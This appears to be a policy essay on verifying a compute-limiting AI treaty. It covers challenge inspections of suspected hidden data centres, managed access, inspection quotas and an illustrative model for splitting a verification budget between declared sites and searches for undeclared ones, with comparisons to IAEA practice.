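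A state could keep employees from contacting inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person meetings, and letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared so that they can recognize false statements. This is a good idea for declared sites, but staff at an undeclared site would never get such a meeting and might not know that the site was undeclared. An inspectorate could help them by letting anyone ask in confidence whether an address is on the register.

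### One challenge inspection, from tip to finding

Suppose a cooling engineer in country B reports that he installed chillers for 5 megawatts of heat in a vaccine warehouse with hardly any cold rooms. Analysts at the treaty's technical body find that the warehouse draws 5 megawatts day and night. Customs records show that a trading company at the same address imported 625 servers with eight AI chips each. None of these 5,000 chips is on the register.

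Country A could ask B to explain, but the draft would give B 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, and B might guess which building A suspects. If the chips are H100s, they could reach the draft's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a little over two days, according to figures from Scher and colleagues that assume a fast, less precise number format. A therefore requests a challenge inspection immediately, and the United States and China both approve.

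B now has 24 hours to open the warehouse. Meanwhile, officials from other parties may watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles leaving it. But the draft doesn't explain how they would get there before B could start emptying the building. Both A and B must approve the inspection team, so the technical body keeps lists of acceptable inspectors to avoid an argument at this stage.

If the team finds the 5,000 chips, it doesn't have to work out what they were computing. The draft prohibits keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility, so their presence is a violation.

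Suppose instead that the team finds empty racks and a few ordinary servers. The electricity meter shows that consumption fell from 5 megawatts to 0.2 on the night after the council's decision. B says that a tenant moved out and left no address. The inspectors can report that B has failed to account for 5,000 imported chips, but not that anyone trained a forbidden model.

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings like this. Inspectors could ask for clarification, conduct a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks at particular places or require a temporary shutdown of some clusters, and governments could impose partial penalties. In this case, inspectors would next investigate the trading company and whoever drove the trucks. If the engineer was wrong and the warehouse stores vaccine, they can close the case.

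### What remains if the chips are gone

Servers leave behind nothing as lasting as the uranium particles at Turquzabad. An operator that has encrypted its data can make it unreadable in seconds by deleting the key. Removing the chips takes longer. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. The table is based on ten teams working without a break, each taking 15 minutes to disconnect a server and load it onto a truck.

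| Chips | Servers | Weight | Time to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 1.7 tonnes | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 125 | 16 tonnes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 160 tonnes | 31 hours |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 1,600 tonnes | 13 days |

With 24 hours' notice, these teams could empty a site with several thousand chips, but not one with 100,000. Larger teams could work faster, but they and their trucks would be easier to notice. Small sites are the harder problem, particularly if the operator keeps its chips in shipping containers that a truck can tow away.

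The power connection, chillers and racks would probably still be there when inspectors arrived. They would suggest a data center, but not necessarily one used for AI. Better evidence may come from the utility's meter readings, customs files and delivery records. A government could alter these records once it knew which building was under suspicion. If the treaty required states to deposit copies every month, a government would have to falsify them before it knew what inspectors would look for.

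Owners would have much more warning at the start of an agreement. An appendix to the draft suggests registering clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. The owner of 500 chips could have about three months to move them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that working in stages gives states more opportunity to hide chips, but inspectors could not visit every small cluster on the first day.

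### Secrets and spying

Data centers can hold military secrets, customers' data and valuable models. The usual way to protect these during an inspection is managed access, which limits what inspectors can see. Inspectors who only need to rule out a large AI cluster don't have to read any files. The host could turn off the screens, cover the labels and let the inspectors choose a few cabinets to open. At a site with permitted AI chips, Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out forbidden training without showing them exactly what the chips are doing.

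This should work at a bank but would be harder at an intelligence agency, where even the number and type of machines may be secret. At sensitive declared facilities, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. But a government that wanted to hide a cluster would have good reason to put it in a military building, and nobody has shown how inspectors could confirm that such a building contains no cluster without seeing the host's secrets.

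States may also fear that inspectors are spies, and some of the inspections in Iraq gave them reason to. Under the draft, inspectors report only what concerns the agreement, and the inspected state can reject individual inspectors. But another clause undermines this protection for most countries by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If Brazil admitted inspectors, for example, both governments could learn whatever the inspectors reported.

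A register of data centers could also serve as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection reduce the danger. This reply is more reassuring for a nuclear power than for a country that can't retaliate. The concern is reasonable, since the draft would let members attack AI hardware as a last resort.

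### Harassment and refusal

A hostile government could request one inspection after another to disrupt a rival's companies. The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory. The New START treaty provided for 18 inspections a year on each side, and these were highly structured visits to count and check particular weapons.

A quota makes it important to choose sites well. In the earlier example of screening satellite images, analysts flagged about 405 buildings, of which 5 were hidden data centers. Twenty visits chosen at random would have only a 22 percent chance of finding even one of the data centers. After a second check had cut the list to 24 buildings, 4 of them hidden data centers, twenty visits would almost certainly find at least one. Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors might visit all aluminum smelters, which use as much power as a large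 data center. China has dozens of smelters, so these visits would have to be outside the quota.

A violator could also exploit the quota by planting false tips to use up the year's inspections, because the limit applies to the inspected country, whoever makes the request. Giving each requesting state its own allowance would make this harder. A panel of technical experts could also screen requests, though it would be more useful if it could reject only frivolous or abusive ones, since demanding proof before an inspection would defeat the purpose of inspecting.

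A powerful state can still refuse inspections. Baker and colleagues note that other governments could presume that a state refusing to cooperate has something to hide, and that a treaty could make the refusal a violation. North Korea's refusal in 1993 was such a violation.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a hidden site, and that a guilty state would refuse an inspection 90 percent of the time. If innocent states refuse 30 percent of the time to protect their secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden site to

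(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 percent.

If innocent states refuse only 5 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance to 67 percent. Good managed access therefore makes a refusal more suspicious, because it gives an innocent state less reason to keep inspectors out.

Under the draft, however, either the United States or China could block an inspection by withholding its approval in the council. This would not break the treaty, and neither country would ever have to refuse an inspection that the council had ordered. If one country blocked an inspection, the other could impose sanctions or, if it had credible evidence of a serious violation, use sabotage or force. These options are dangerous between nuclear powers, and an inspection might have made them unnecessary.

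Negotiators could change the rule so that an inspection went ahead unless both council members objected. Each government would then have to accept inspections of its own military sites at its rival's request. The United States dropped a similar proposal from the INF negotiations rather than accept such inspections. Managed access and quotas would make the rule easier to accept, but neither would let a government keep inspectors out of a building it considers too secret to show.

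## How should a fixed verification budget be divided?

Money spent on sensors in declared data centers can't also pay for analysts who look for hidden ones. The simple model below illustrates what the best division depends on. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how detection rises with spending on either task.

### An illustrative model

Let the whole budget be 1. The verification body spends a share x on declared sites and the rest, 1 − x, on searching. Its chances of detecting a violation are

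declared site: 1 − e<sup>−3x</sup>

hidden site: 1 − e<sup>−0.5(1 − x)</sup>

where e is a constant, about 2.718. Each extra sum of money achieves less than the one before. The first tenth of the budget gives a 26 percent chance of detection at declared sites, and the second tenth adds 19 percentage points. Searching is much less productive. A tenth of the budget gives a 5 percent chance of finding a hidden site, and even the whole budget gives only 39 percent, compared with 95 percent at declared sites.

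It may seem sensible to spend most of the money where it detects the most. But suppose the cheater knows how the body divides its budget and would gain as much from a hidden site as from a declared one. If the body splits its money evenly, it detects 78 percent of violations at declared sites and 22 percent of those at hidden ones, so the cheater hides. The body does best by making the two chances equal:

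3x = 0.5(1 − x), so x = 0.5 / 3.5 ≈ 0.14.

The verifier should therefore spend 14 percent on declared sites and 86 percent on searching for undeclared ones. This split detects a violation about 35 percent of the time, whether it takes place at a declared site or a hidden one. Declared sites get the smaller share because a little money is enough to make cheating there as risky as hiding.

A hidden site will often be worth less to the cheater, since it probably has fewer chips and worse support. Suppose it is worth 0.3 of a declared one. The cheater now compares the two gains, each multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. The body equalizes these:

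e<sup>−3x</sup> = 0.3 × e<sup>−0.5(1 − x)</sup>, so x = (0.5 − ln 0.3) / 3.5 ≈ 0.49,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Worth of a hidden site (declared site = 1) | Share spent on declared sites | Detection at declared sites | Detection of hidden sites | Cheater's expected undetected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 35% | 35% | 0.65 |
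| 0.5 | 34% | 64% | 28% | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 77% | 23% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 91% | 9% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 95% | Almost 0% | 0.05 |

As hidden sites become less valuable, the body finds fewer of them, but the cheater also gains less. Anything that keeps hidden computing small, such as tracking chips from the factory, therefore justifies spending more on declared sites. Suppose the hidden site is worth 0.3 and tracking would take 20 percent of the budget. In the model, tracking would be worth that money if it cut the hidden site's value by about a tenth. If it halved the value, the body would spend 66 percent of the budget on declared sites and 14 percent on searching, and the cheater's expected gain would fall from 0.23 to 0.14.

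The value of a hidden site depends on what the cheater wants and where the agreement sets its limits. A state trying to overtake the rest of the world with 0.25 percent of its chips has little to gain. But if the agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousand hidden H100s can complete a forbidden run in a month. A state that wants only that one model might value the hidden site almost as much as a declared one, and the best split would then be close to the one in the top row of the table.

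### What the model leaves out

Large penalties would change the answer by strengthening the case for searching, because they make the hidden site's smaller prize matter less. Suppose a cheater that the body detects loses 1, as much as it could have gained at a declared site. With 49 percent of the budget on declared sites, cheating there has an expected value of −0.54, but a hidden site is still worth very slightly more than complying. If the body moves money into searching until declared sites get 27 percent, both routes have an expected value of about −0.10, and a state that cares only about expected value complies.

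False alarms weaken that case. At a declared site, inspectors can often resolve an odd reading by re-running some of the work. A false alarm from satellite images may send them to a cold-storage warehouse, and the earlier example of screening 20,000 buildings produced about 400 such alarms. The model does not include the cost of those visits or the political damage.

It also leaves out fixed costs. A search team needs analysts, images and people who know the country before it can find anything, and every declared site needs its own cameras and seals. A body with a very small budget might do one of these jobs properly and hardly do the other.

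The most serious omission is the help each activity gives the other. If inspectors have a sound inventory of declared chips, searchers know how many are missing and which company last held them. If this knowledge doubled the productivity of searching in the example with a 49 percent share, the chance of finding a hidden site would rise from 23 to 40 percent at no extra cost. Searchers can help inspectors too, for instance by finding a supplier who also sold unreported chips to a declared site.

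Finally, a real cheater may not know how the budget is divided. A verification body can publish its total spending without saying which buildings its analysts are studying, and it can choose some visits at random. The cheater then has to guess which route is safer.

### How the IAEA divides its money

According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), nuclear verification gets €171.4 million in 2026, or 39 percent of the agency's regular operating budget. The table groups the budget lines by purpose (shares are rounded).

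| Purpose | Millions of euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three operations divisions, which carry out safeguards in groups of states | 68.6 | 40% |
| Instruments | 25.0 | 15% |
| Computing and communications | 18.2 | 11% |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 11% |
| Planning, special projects and other verification | 14.6 | 9% |
| Information analysis | 14.4 | 8% |
| Laboratory services | 12.6 | 7% |

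The agency does not divide this budget between declared and undeclared activities. Doing so would be hard because the same inspector may count fuel in the morning and ask to enter a neighboring building in the afternoon, and the laboratories test samples from both kinds of work.

The inspection counts allow a rough estimate of the share spent looking for undeclared work. In 2018, 183 of 3,011 field activities, or 6 percent, were complementary-access visits, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. If we assign 6 percent of the operations divisions' money to the search and add everything the agency spends on information analysis and laboratories, the total is €31 million, or 18 percent of the verification budget. This probably overstates how much of the spending on those three items goes to the search, because analysts and laboratories also check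 declared material, but it leaves out the instruments and computers that searchers use.

So the agency seems to spend far more on declared material than on looking for undeclared work. It may still be searching enough, because national intelligence services do much of the searching and have much larger budgets. In the model, if other governments already had an independent 40 percent chance of finding a hidden site worth 0.3, the inspectorate should spend 63 percent of its own money on declared sites instead of 49 percent. An AI inspectorate could also favor declared sites if it trusted governments to share what they found. The risk is that a government may keep quiet about a violation to shield a friendly state or protect a source.

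Inspectors' time is even scarcer than the budget suggests. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. That averages about 38 inspectors a day for the whole world, only slightly more than the 30 the INF Treaty allowed at a single missile plant. According to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, inspectors carried out almost 3,000 field activities at more than 1,400 facilities and other places in 2025. The article also reports that the head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, mentioned the agency's limited resources when he presented these results.

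Instruments can save some of this time. Cameras and radiation sensors that send their data to Vienna spare inspectors a trip to collect it. But the equipment has to be replaced eventually. In mid-2025 the IAEA had about 55,600 pieces of safeguards equipment and other registered items, which had cost more than €259 million. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacing its equipment will cost more than the funding it has historically received for this. An AI inspectorate that put a sensor on every server would face similar replacement costs, leaving less money for searching when the sensors wore out.

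### Did low-risk states get too much attention?

Critics have long complained that the IAEA spent too much effort on declared facilities in states that nobody seriously suspected. Under its older rules, the number of inspections depended mainly on a facility's type and how much nuclear material it held. Canada, Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries, so they took up much of the inspection effort. A state with a few small declared facilities and a secret program would have received much less.

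The agency's present method, which starts from the routes a state could take to a weapon, partly addresses this. Its legal basis is a clause in the 1972 model agreement under which the agency should concentrate on stages of the fuel cycle from which a state could readily make weapons, and do as little as possible elsewhere. Inspectors also save effort by pursuing several goals on one visit and by planning visits to neighboring facilities together.

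This method resembles the model above in that the agency puts more effort into the routes most useful to a cheater. But its use so far is a poor test of whether effort has moved toward hidden programs, because by mid-2025 the agency had applied the refined version only to states for which it had already concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was still adapting the method for the others. Where the number of field visits fell, inspectors may have more time for harder cases, but the published budget doesn't show how much the agency spends on each state.

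Moving effort between states also causes resentment. When the IAEA explained its plans in the early 2010s, Russia and several other governments worried that political judgments and foreign intelligence would decide which states it inspected. The agency now says it differentiates between states "without discrimination" because it uses technical criteria, but this may not reassure a state that gets extra inspections.

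If an AI inspectorate assigned inspectors in proportion to the number of declared chips, it would send most of them to the United States, which has more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's estimate. China might consider that appropriate, but American companies would probably object that inspectors were counting declared chips there while someone else built a hidden data center. The parties could agree on a minimum level of monitoring for every declared chip and let the inspectorate assign the remaining effort according to published criteria.

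The agency has also had to do more work on a fixed budget. Its officials proposed a budget for 2026–2027 that would keep pace with prices. Member states froze it at the 2025 level, cutting €51 million from the proposal over two years, even though the agency was already safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material. In EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, the European Union accepted the draft budget update for 2027 but warned that "real cuts" could not continue without affecting the agency's work.

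Budget pressure would be much greater for AI, because the world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the cost of monitoring grew at the same rate and the budget didn't, the same money would achieve less at declared sites. In the model, with a hidden site worth 0.3, one year of such growth would make it best to spend the entire budget on declared sites, and the cheater's expected gain would still rise from 0.23 to about 0.32. Negotiators could avoid this by charging owners a monitoring fee for each declared chip, so that the budget grew with the work.

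### What the eight AI proposals emphasize

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements by the problem each is meant to solve. They concluded that the proposals focus more on controlling chips in monitored facilities than on making sure that new chips enter such facilities or finding hidden ones. The table below adds up their entries. Each entry means that one proposal contains at least one measure of a given type.

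| Purpose | Types of measure | Entries across the eight proposals | Share of possible entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling chips in monitored facilities | 15 | 56 | 47% |
| Tracking and restricting new chips | 11 | 34 | 39% |
| Finding hidden chips | 8 | 30 | 47% |

The average proposal includes just under half of the possible types of measure both for monitoring facilities and for finding hidden chips. The proposals contain almost twice as many measures for the first task because Koopmanschap and Barten distinguished 15 types for it and only 8 for the second. They treated satellite surveillance in visible and infrared light as one type but listed on-chip and off-chip verification separately. They also counted challenge inspections as a way to control monitored facilities, though inspectors can use them at undeclared sites too.

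The differences between individual proposals are better evidence. All eight include measures for monitored facilities and for tracking or restricting new chips. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include nothing for finding hidden chips, although both set strict limits on training. The proposal by Wasil and colleagues has four types of measure for finding hidden chips and two for monitored facilities. These counts don't measure how much money anyone would spend, since a proposal can mention satellites in one sentence and devote twenty pages to chip security.

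Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous, and that the success of verification will depend on it. But they caution that researchers should not necessarily concentrate on it, because progress there may be harder. They don't know whether present methods miss small sites because nobody has worked on the problem enough, or because no method can tell small sites from ordinary buildings.

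In the model, if hidden and declared sites are worth the same, a breakthrough that doubles the productivity of monitoring declared sites raises the overall chance of detection from 35 to only 37 percent, even after the body has divided its budget again. A 9 percent improvement in searching would have the same effect. If a hidden site is worth only 0.3 times as much as a declared one, searching would have to improve by 55 percent to match the breakthrough in monitoring.

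If hidden sites are valuable, even slow progress in searching for them may be worth more than rapid progress in monitoring declared ones. The argument for caution about spending on searches is much more persuasive if chip tracking works and hidden sites stay small. That argument also applies best to research spending. A government that decides not to fund a new satellite program may still have good reason to pay analysts to use the satellites it has.

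### The arguments over priorities

Scher and Thiergart make the strongest case for putting chips first. They cite the narrow supply chain, the difficulty of finding hidden buildings, and export controls, which can concentrate chips in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments that have to cooperate. Their list of technologies that need an early start includes secure processors, trusted data centers for re-running work, registers of chips, and better protection against model theft, but no new method for finding hidden data centers.

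A good reason to fund this work now is that engineers need years to develop a secure processor, while a government can hire more image analysts fairly quickly. But tracking can't find chips that a state hid before tracking began, so a verification body that put all its early money into tracking would be weakest when it had the most chips to locate.

The main argument for giving priority to declared sites is how much computing they contain. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a hidden project with half a million H100-equivalents is too small and slow to threaten a world that has hundreds of times as many. But at a very large declared site, the error in the accounts could hide more chips than several secret data centers would hold. Good monitoring would also let permitted work continue, which Koopmanschap and Barten argue would make governments more willing to accept an agreement. If inspectors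 could guarantee compliance only by switching the chips off, few companies would support an agreement.

This case is weaker if a fairly small cluster can do serious damage. It also depends on a reliable estimate of how many chips are hidden, which requires tracking chips or searching for them.

Supporters of putting searching first can cite the nuclear record. Blix compared declared sites to the area under a street lamp to argue for searching beyond them, and Baker found no good substitute for tips from national intelligence. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in enforcing limits on AI research. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if hidden sites go undiscovered, inspectors monitor only the computing that "actors choose to show".

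The record doesn't support spending most of the money on searches without leads. In nearly every nuclear case, somebody had information about a particular place before inspectors went there. A general search might take a year to make a small difference, while inspectors with a good lead could find out in an afternoon whether a building holds an undeclared data center. An inspectorate would probably do better to pay for people who can receive tips, check them against sales and electricity records, and get a team to a building within a day. It could also keep part of its budget unassigned until a lead arrives.

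Whistleblower programs and interviews can expose a violation at any kind of site, so they have supporters on all sides. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective and note that they have a strong precedent. They also need little new technology. In the model, a program that took a tenth of the budget would be worth the money if it had more than about a 4 percent chance of exposing a violation, whichever route the cheater chose. That threshold is low, but a government that threatens its engineers' families might still keep the program below it.

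### Changing the split over time

The best division will change over the life of the agreement. At the start, much of the budget should go to locating existing chips, including any that states did not declare. Much of this work helps with both monitoring and searching, because inspectors need a register of chips before they can monitor one or notice that it is missing.

If the register proves accurate and new chips stay under control, the hidden stock will shrink as a share of the world's computing, and inspectors can move money to declared sites. In the model, if a hidden site's worth fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the declared sites' share of the budget would rise from 49 to 80 percent.

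The trend could later reverse. As training methods improve, the same hidden chips can do more, so a site that posed almost no threat in the agreement's second year might pose a serious one by the sixth. The inspectorate would then have to move money back into searching, after it had hired technicians for declared sites and perhaps let its analysts go. Reviewing the split every year and keeping a small search team throughout could make this easier, because analysts who have studied a country's power grid and construction industry for five years will notice things that new ones miss.
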